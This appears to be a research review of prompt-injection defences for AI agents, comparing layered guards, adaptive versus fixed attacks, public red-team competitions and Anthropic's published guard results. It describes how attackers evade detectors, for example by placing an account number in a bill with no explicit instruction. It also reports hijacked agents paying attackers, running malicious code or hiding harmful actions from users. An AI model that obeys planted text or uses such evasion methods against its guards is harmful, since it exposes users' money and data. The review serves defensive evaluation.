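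A second guard can reduce or increase false alarms, depending on how the developer connects it. Suppose it has the same error rates as the guard in the example, and the two guards' errors are independent. If either guard can block an item, they catch 99 of the 100 attacks but raise nearly 20,000 false alarms. If the second guard checks only the items that the first has flagged, and the system blocks an item only when both agree, about 100 false alarms remain and 45% of all alarms are real, but the pair misses 19 attacks instead of ten.

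These calculations treat the guard's error rates as fixed, but both depend on what it reads. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' tests, changing only the mix of harmless records moved the share of alarms that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%. Detection varies even more. In Liu's tests, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on one benchmark but 2.1% on AgentDojo. The best of the 15 detectors caught 82.2% on AgentDojo, so the assumed detection rate of 90% is generous. The share of attacks is also uncertain and could rise sharply for a targeted company.

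### Block, allow or escalate

Running a large model on every item takes a lot of computation, so some pipelines reserve it for difficult cases. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one called GuardChain, which has three stages: a filter that looks for suspicious text patterns, a small classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, and a neural model that runs on a graphics processor. A score above 0.65 blocks the prompt, a score below 0.35 allows it, and anything in between goes to the next stage. Of the prompts like those in its training data, only 1.9% reached the neural model.

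GuardChain saves money by letting some prompts through without consulting every guard. One confident mistake is enough to let an attack through, so its miss rate is not the rate at which all three stages would miss the same attack. The small classifier confidently allowed 72% of jailbreaks from sources missing from its training data, so the neural model never received them. When the neural model checked every prompt, it caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks from those sources, but its reported accuracy implies that it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test.

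Majhi and colleagues chose this design partly because a small classifier and the neural model seemed to make different mistakes. When at least one model got a prompt wrong, both did 23% of the time. Each erred on only about 4% of prompts, so if their errors were unrelated, this overlap would have been about 2%. The two models complement each other, but much less than independent guards would. The prompts were jailbreaks and harmless requests that a user might type, so the overlap could be quite different for instructions hidden in tool results.

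A guard can also refer an action to a person, in which case its miss rate depends on whether anyone is there to respond. One judge in Yang's tests, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% counting referrals as catches and 9.8% counting them as misses. The figures above for the Claude models and the rules count referrals as catches.

### Testing the pipeline as a whole

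A developer may not be able to predict what several guards will do together, even after learning which items each one flags on its own. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven guards against jailbreaks around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023. When they tested each guard separately on 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one guard. The full pipeline refused 83. Some of the guards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, so the combination produced refusals that no guard had produced alone.

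The extra guards added little protection. Against an automated attacker, the strongest guard alone let through 3% of attacks and all seven together let through 2%, a difference too small for the test to confirm. The best of the other six guards let through 65% of attacks by itself. Those six together let through 57%, more than the 47% expected from their separate results.

Alotaibi and Ahmed chose harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so ordinary office mail would probably cause fewer refusals. Their guards were also built to stop jailbreaks, so the findings may not apply to injections in tool results. But the same problem can arise in an agent whenever a guard edits what it checks. PromptArmor, for example, deletes suspected instructions before the agent reads a message, so an action guard behind it receives different tool calls than it would alone.

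## Do guards still work when the attacker adapts to them?

Classifier guards miss far more attacks when the attacker can revise the text after each failure. Most published miss rates come from fixed sets of attacks, which a guard's developer can study in advance. When researchers let people or programs keep trying, the attackers got past every classifier tested in a large share of cases. Some guards did slow them down, and some agents resisted most attacks without any guard.

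### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

An input guard may block every attack in a standard test because it has learned their wording. AgentDojo's most widely used attack, for example, is a blunt command. If the office assistant's guard blocks that command, an attacker can make the same request in a routine-looking note about invoices, which the test does not cover.

A good score may also come from the agent rather than the guard. In *AutoDojo*, the standard attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no guard, so any guard tested with that agent and attack would look almost perfect.

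*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use "adaptive" in two ways. In machine learning, it often describes an attacker who knows which defence they face. In computer security, it describes one who keeps refining the attack by interacting with the target. An attacker may fit only one definition. Someone who sends a single email designed to pass Prompt Guard 2 fits the first, and someone who sends fifty different emails without knowing which guard the office has fits the second.

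Many earlier defences for image-recognition programs also resisted fixed attacks but failed when someone adapted the attack to them. In 2020, one team broke 13 defences that their developers had already tested against adaptive attacks, according to *AutoDojo*. Surviving an adaptive test is better evidence that a defence works than surviving a fixed one, but a more capable attacker may still succeed.

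### Twelve defences, tested one at a time

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One was MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to ignore planted instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the new attack succeeded in 96% of cases.

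Four of the defences were detectors: Protect AI's, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's commercial guard, Model Armor. The researchers tested them on 80 AgentDojo cases with an automated attacker, in which a language model wrote and revised the planted text. The attacker had up to 800 tries per case and received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each one. The table gives the results when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the third column, an attack counts as successful if at least one try worked.

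| Guard | Cases in which the fixed attack worked | Cases in which the adaptive attack worked | Median tries until the first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues did not report the detectors' false-alarm rates, but the last column shows how false alarms affected ordinary tasks. PIGuard stopped the most attacks but almost halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. Prompt Guard 2 interrupted very little work, but it mainly raised the adaptive attacker's median number of tries from 13 to 21. The researchers doubted that the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage if an operator adjusted them to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

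A fixed test was even less informative with a more resistant agent, GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked, with or without a guard, but the adaptive attack worked in 75% of cases without a guard, 75% with Prompt Guard 2, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. It worked in 81% of cases with Protect AI's detector, but that figure excludes cases in which the detector mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an injection and removed it.

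Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user's request. A detector that checks such a text out of context cannot block it without also blocking a lot of ordinary business writing. Aim's researchers had exploited this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email that read like instructions to a person.

The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in 40 challenges. At least one person beat each challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated attacker tried, the contestants together succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. Hundreds of people have an advantage over one run of a program, but the best individual who attempted all 29 also did slightly better, succeeding in 75%.

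Most individual submissions in the contest failed. In the challenge with Prompt Guard 2, between 1.0% and 23.8% of submissions worked, depending on the agent. For five of the six agents, the success rate was higher with the guard than without it, but the guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Success rates depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted a text that already worked, so they are a poor measure of how much protection a guard adds.

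Each test put one defence around an agent, so the results do not show how well a full pipeline would work. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also worked against several guards combined, but give no figures. An action guard might still block a payment prompted by a text that passes PIGuard, and finding one text that gets past both could take many more tries. McKenzie and colleagues showed that an attacker can find such a text for layered guards against misuse, but their success rates may not carry over to an agent with a mailbox. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a broader defence, because they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

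### An attacker who sees only successes

*AutoDojo*, first posted in June 2026, gave its automated attacker much less help. The attacker was not told which defence the agent had, and its only feedback was how many times each version of its text had worked. It had six rounds to improve the text, and the same text had to work for several different user requests. The paper tested the attacker against ten defences and five models. The table shows the results for eight of the defences with GPT-4o-mini, the agent on which PIGuard did worst. The success rates are shares of 389 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

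| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Protect AI's detector | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that a classifier flags | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
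| DataFilter | A language model rewrites tool results without the injection | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Plans the tool calls in advance and checks departures from the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive arguments that come from untrusted content | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Writes the plan before reading untrusted content and tracks where data comes from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

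The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one because the researchers required it to produce a new text. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so the higher of the two figures is more realistic.

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that an attacker had altered. PIGuard removed most of the fixed attack from the bill, which left nothing for the agent to act on. The adaptive attack placed the attacker's account number among the payment details and used no sentence that read as an explicit instruction, so PIGuard passed the bill unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

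Open-ended requests remained the riskiest even with a guard in place. With PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when it left the action itself open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but the same pattern appeared with other classifiers and other agents.

With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL, ROPE, DRIFT and Progent resisted the attacks best. They work mainly by limiting what the agent can do rather than by recognising the attacker's text, but these limits can also block legitimate work. CaMeL reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.7% to 26.3%. Progent reduced it by only a few points on the same benchmark, but on a second one with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without a defence.

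GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer agents resisted the adaptive attack much better. With PIGuard in place, the attack succeeded in 10.5% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. But the attack succeeded against Haiku in only 1.8% of cases without a guard, and PIGuard cut the share of tasks Haiku completed from 70.2% to 47.4%. PIGuard's security benefit may not be so small against a stronger attacker, since Nasr and colleagues beat a fairly resistant agent in most cases by giving their program many more tries.

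Training PIGuard on the texts that got past it would probably help against similar ones, but the attacker could then run the same program against the retrained guard. Whoever adapts last has the advantage, and an operator who has installed a guard has to wait for the attacker to adapt to it.

### An output filter that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports one guard that an adaptive attacker did not beat, though its task was unusually easy. The chatbot's system prompt contained three invented secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An automated attacker, posing as the user, tried to make the chatbot reveal them, sending ten messages per round and adapting to the replies. The attacks were direct injections, and the chatbot had no tools to misuse.

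The researchers tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name and phrases from its instructions. The table shows how long seven of the configurations lasted.

| Defence | Round in which a reply scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| Input guard that combined pattern rules with a language model | 39 |
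| Rules in the system prompt against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's message, so that the model treats it as data | 84 |
| An explicit order of priority between the developer and the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never, in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | Never, in 500 rounds |

A short test would have missed most of these failures. After 25 rounds, the chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt had leaked at most a fragment of its instructions. In round 277, it leaked nearly everything. The other defences that broke also went through a long period of minor leaks or none before a sudden serious one.

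The output filter was a deterministic rule, a check in ordinary program code whose result does not depend on a model's judgement. It blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt. The researchers repeated the test of the filter, alone and with the other defences, and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. Even if an attacker persuaded the chatbot to write down a secret, the persuasion would not affect the filter's text comparison.

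The perfect result is partly due to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Both the filter and the score checked for exact matches, so a reply with an encoded or reworded secret would have passed the filter and scored zero for leakage. They acknowledge this gap. The test therefore shows only that no secrets leaked in their original form.

This kind of filter suits passwords and access codes, because a developer can list them in advance and they are useful only if exact. Like GitHub's scan for credentials, it would do little to protect the office assistant's salary records. It is safest to keep credentials out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also advise, and have the program that carries out the tool call supply them.

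The researchers also removed the output filter and left the other defences in place. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 then leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1, too low for even one secret to have appeared in its original form. Each of those defences had failed badly on its own, so this is encouraging evidence for defence in depth. But it comes from one campaign against one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and encoded secrets would not have been counted here either. Most of the researchers worked for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing and which the paper recommends.

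### A public competition against 13 agents

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a three-week competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents running on 13 models, in tasks such as sorting mail, reviewing code and approving bookings on a website. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

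The competition tested the models' own resistance to attacks, without separate guards. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so the contestants had not run out of attacks by the end.

At least one attacker fooled Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and nobody did in the other 24. An attacker's chances depend heavily on what the agent is doing and what the attacker wants from it, so it would be wrong to conclude that someone who makes 200 attempts on the model will probably succeed once. Attackers fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario.

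Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the tested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds such a text can reuse it on other targets, and changing the model behind an agent may not stop it.

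Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers can train their models on attacks from earlier rounds, so regular repetition should keep the results useful for longer than those of a fixed benchmark.

### When more training attacks don't help

Developers often respond to adaptive attacks by generating thousands of their own and training the agent to resist them. The number of attacks can be misleading, as He and colleagues found in November 2026. They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks, which covered 69% of the tasks. RL-Hammer produced 4,282, which covered 33%.

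The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in new ways. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. They used two training methods, one that rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker and one that had it imitate recorded examples of correct behaviour. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of three new attacks hijacked.

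| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, correctly reported that agents trained on the larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of the four tests, but only the first row shows a large difference. The two collections for Llama were almost the same size, 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so the Llama rows are weak evidence about the effect of training on more attacks. The experiment compared two trained agents, so it does not show that training made any agent weaker than it had been before.

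The likely explanation is that once an attack program finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it. An agent trained on the resulting attacks learns to resist thousands of versions of that trick but remains vulnerable to others. He and colleagues estimated how many techniques each collection of attacks covered, and found that both programs stopped adding much variety early on.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward for finding a new technique and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. After this training, attackers who revised their text about 250 times per task hijacked at most 10% of the 40 tasks on each of the three models tested, and Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before training. Zorz notes that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates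 would probably be lower on a typical selection.

These experiments all trained the agent, not a guard. But a classifier guard also learns from a collection of attacks, so a vendor's claim to have trained one on thousands of injections means little without a measure of how varied the injections were.

### Do real attackers get so many tries?

A stranger who emails the office assistant usually can't see which guard it has, what the employee will ask or why an attempt failed. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, gave their program hundreds of tries and the detector's scores. The contestants in Gray Swan's competition could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text. *AutoDojo* similarly argues that Nasr's results show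 whether a defence can be broken in principle, not how well it would work in practice.

Nasr and colleagues defend their choice with a principle from nineteenth-century cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They tested whether the defences worked and did not try to measure the effort needed to break them. They consider a defence insecure if it fails after a day's computing on ordinary rented hardware. This is a reasonable standard for an agent that can make large payments, since a thief could easily afford the computing. It is less helpful to a small office that wants to know how many of next month's malicious emails will get through.

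Extra tries helped the attacker only slightly, and extra information had mixed effects. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker in *AutoDojo* succeeded in 26.0% of cases after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. When the researchers also gave it the guard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%, because its text got past the guard more often but was worse at steering the agent. Nasr and colleagues found that information helped more against MELON, a guard that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that still occur. Their program beat MELON in 76% of cases without details of how the guard worked and in 95% with them.

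Attackers can also get some of this feedback in real life. Someone trying to redirect payments will notice when money arrives, even if the failures are invisible. Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard 2 are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy without alerting anyone. Attackers can also buy many products and test their guards directly. Aim's researchers worked through the guards in Microsoft 365 Copilot one at a time before they had a working attack. Such practice can't reveal details like an office's own thresholds or its unpublished payment rules, so these are worth keeping private, although nobody should depend on their secrecy.

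Many real attackers do not seem to adapt to guards yet. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Such text is aimed at any agent that happens to read it, and much of what Google found in its scan of the web was crude. Results on fixed attacks may be a fair guide to how well a guard handles such pages, provided the test includes similar ones, but they are a poor guide to how it would handle an attacker who targets a particular company and is prepared to keep trying.

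Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low success rate can matter when an agent reads thousands of outside texts a day, because an attacker can spread many attempts over many victims. A public bug bounty that Gray Swan organised in late 2026 may provide better evidence about complete products. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a three-week contest in which participants use indirect injections to attack production agent systems, the software that surrounds a model in actual use.

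## What do developers' figures show about layered guards in their products?

Most of the tests described so far put a guard around an experimental agent. Developers can also test the guards they ship, and Anthropic has published results for several of its agents with guards switched on and off. An attack can fail because the model ignores the planted text, or because a guard stops the model when it follows the text. If a developer publishes only the final attack success rate, a buyer can't tell whether the model or the guard stopped the attacks, or how much protection would remain if one of them failed.

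Most of the figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model about its abilities and safety tests.

### The two layers of auto mode

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes auto mode, the company's strongest set of guards against injection. An input guard checks each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. An action guard, a classifier, checks the tool calls the model proposes and blocks potentially dangerous ones.

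Anthropic calls the input guard a "probe". It explains what its probes do but not how they work, so they may differ from the probes in earlier sections, which read a model's activations. Many Anthropic products run the probes, and some also offer auto mode, which had become the default in Claude Code by September 2026.

Anthropic says one layer acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions "so that the two layers fail independently". Placing guards at different points doesn't guarantee this, and Anthropic does not report how often the action guard misses attacks that the probes missed.

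### Attacks on a browser agent

Anthropic tested its models' browser use in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, across 129 simulated scenarios. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the planted text. The company chose scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack, made ten attempts in each, and used a program to check whether the injection had worked.

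The table shows results for models that reasoned before answering, a setting Anthropic calls "thinking". A scenario counts as broken if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts, no guards | Scenarios broken, no guards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
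| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

The results for Opus 4.8 are better evidence that the guards work than those for Opus 5. Without the guards, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, and with them, one did. No attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with the guards, but only about 48 had succeeded without them, so the guards had much less to stop.

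With auto mode on, attacks succeed at almost the same rate against each model. Without it, they succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models. A company that chose a model by its score with auto mode on would not notice this difference until an attack got past the guards.

The comparison also overstates what a customer gains by turning on auto mode, because Claude Cowork always runs the probes and nobody uses it in the "no guards" configuration. Anthropic gives no browser results for the probes alone, so readers can't calculate how much the action guard adds. In a separate test of coding agents, the probes cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70%. If they did equally well in the browser, about 120 attempts would have got past them, and the action guard would have stopped all but one. However,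 the probes may have done much better or worse in the browser than in coding.

The cost is also unclear, because Anthropic does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless actions in this test.

### What zero out of 129 means

The true rate of broken scenarios could be above zero even though the test found none in 129. A scenario counts as broken if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all relevant scenarios, and a share *p* of all relevant scenarios would break, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%, so the result would support an upper bound of about 2.3% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, a test of this size would still find no broken scenario 27% of the time.

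Ten attempts in one scenario share the same task and surroundings, so they provide much less information than attempts in ten different scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would therefore make the bound too low, at about 0.23%.

Anthropic selected the scenarios, so they were not a random sample, and nobody has a list of all the situations a browser agent will meet from which to draw one. The selection made the test harder than ordinary use in one way, because the agent always encountered a high-quality attack, but it could also have left out whole kinds of attack that the guards handle badly. The 2.3% figure therefore describes how much a test of this size could show at best, and a company can't use it to estimate its own risk.

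### Had the attackers adapted to the guards?

In the July card, Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a revised version with 110 scenarios in more detail. The attackers developed their texts by testing them against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran these texts against newer models. The September card does not mention letting the attackers revise their texts against the probes or the action guard.

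The attacks were therefore adapted to an older model but, as far as the published account shows, not to the guards. PIGuard also stopped every fixed attack in Nasr and colleagues' tests but usually failed against an adaptive one. Auto mode may be much stronger, but the browser test can't establish that.

In the revised test, auto mode again stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. One attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, an earlier model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them, including those against unguarded models, were in low-severity scenarios.

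The news site The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but noted in the article that the zero applied only with auto mode on. Even with that limit, "solved" is too strong, because the attackers in the test apparently had no chance to adapt their attacks to the guards.

In August 2026, Willison wrote about an attack on a different product, an injection that got past auto mode in Claude Code with Opus 5. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a page of machine-written summaries, reports that the attack worked 80% of the time and led the agent to run malicious code. This is weak evidence for the exact percentage, especially without the number of attempts. But an attack that works repeatedly is enough to show that the zero from the browser test does not extend to everything auto mode protects.

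Live attacks on a finished product would be more informative. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported results from a bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

### Probes alone in coding and computer use

Anthropic also tested the probes without the action guard, using Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. For the coding test, Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against the newer ones. In the computer-use test, where the agent worked through a graphical interface, Shade had adapted directly to the 14 scenarios. The table gives the July results with thinking turned on.

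| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

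In coding, the probes removed about two-thirds of the successful attacks on each model, but they helped much less in computer use. There, they removed just over a quarter of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8, and the number of broken scenarios rose by one. The attack success rate for Opus 5 halved, but only from about 15 successful attempts to seven. Both with and without the probes, all the successes were in a single scenario. In a second pair of runs, Opus 5 did worse with the probes than without them by one attempt in 2,800.

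Anthropic had labelled that second pair "without thinking". Gray Swan later discovered that a change in a default setting had left thinking on in such runs for the Claude 5 models, so the July figures had compared two sets of runs that both used thinking. In the corrected September results for computer use, thinking reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 far more than the probes did. Without probes, attacks succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without thinking and 0.18% with it. The probes lowered the first figure to 3.29% and left the second unchanged.

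For the September card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version of Shade for coding, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The training again used the 40 scenarios in the test. The table shows the results with thinking enabled.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Successes removed by the probes | Scenarios still broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
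| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 had looked nearly immune in July, but attacks on it now succeeded in nine attempts out of ten. The probes stopped four-fifths of these attacks, which could help against an attacker who gets only one try, but they did not protect Opus 5 in any of the 40 scenarios when the attacker got 200 tries.

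Anthropic considers this attacker a useful stress test rather than a realistic threat. Real attackers rarely get so much practice, so 91% is not a good estimate of the chance of a breach. But the test was lenient in another respect, because Anthropic does not describe training Shade against the probes. An attacker who practised on them might get more than a fifth of the working attacks through.

The probes helped surprisingly little with Sonnet 5, the model that resisted best without them. Attacks that fool Sonnet 5 may be harder to spot than most, and the probes may tend to miss them too. If so, the failures of the model and the probes are correlated, and adding probes to a resistant model helps less than their results on a weaker model would suggest. Alternatively, the probes may work less well with Sonnet 5. With the older version of Shade, they had cut successful attacks on it by about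 70%, but the counts were small, falling from about 24 to seven.

Anthropic did not publish results for auto mode against the stronger attacker. That attacker would have been a much harder test of the second layer than the browser scenarios, though the action guard might have stopped most of the remaining attacks.

### When one guard weakens another

The September results also show that a guard built for another purpose can weaken protection against prompt injection. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, Anthropic's products can have Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answer instead. This limits the help a criminal could get, but Opus 4.8 is also much easier to mislead with planted text.

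In the coding test with the older version of Shade, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 0.3% for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that received a valid response, and the attack success rate among these was 9.77%. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. With the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and every successful attack was again on a request that Opus 4.8 answered.

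These figures suggest that Fable 5.1 resists injection very well, but they aren't a fair measure of its resistance because the classifier determined which requests the model answered. The attacks in those requests may have been easier to resist than the ones that went to Opus 4.8. Customers get the whole system, including the fallback, and for coding that system was easier to attack than Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in this test.

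The attack success rate against Opus 5 in the older coding test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. The September test was the first to include the fallback, and Opus 4.8 handled 57% of the requests. The probes then cut the rate to 0.39%, offsetting much of the weakness that the fallback had introduced.

The browser test had the same problem on a smaller scale. Without injection guards, 29 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Of these, 20 had reached Opus 4.8, although that model took over in only 11% of attempts. The one attack that beat auto mode in the September test had also reached Opus 4.8, after a fallback from Fable 5.

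Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. Its most recent public model still has the fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. A developer who adds a guard that changes which model answers should therefore repeat the injection tests on the complete system, even if the new guard is unrelated to injection.

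### Progress since 2025

When Anthropic began a limited trial of Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new guards and 11.2% of the time with them, across 123 test cases. A year later, it reported a success rate of zero for browser use with auto mode. The company has clearly improved its products, but the earlier and later figures come from different attacks, models and scenarios, so the difference between them does not measure the improvement.

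The July browser test is a cleaner comparison because two generations of the same model faced the same attacks. With no guards, the attacks' success rate fell from 31.5% against Opus 4.8 to 3.70% against Opus 5, so at least part of the progress came from the model. Newer guards may also have contributed, but Anthropic doesn't compare old and new guards on a single model.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later in September and, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), described it as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's tests of coding and computer use. Those requests came from the user,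 so a model can become more resistant to injection while also becoming more likely to help a malicious user.

### Comparing models from different developers

The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark allows some comparison between companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers, including Anthropic, using attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. The July version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on many models. The table shows the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

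| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

The benchmark mainly measures the models' own resistance to prompt injection. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra guards and competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may include such guards. If they do, the benchmark understates the Claude models' lead.

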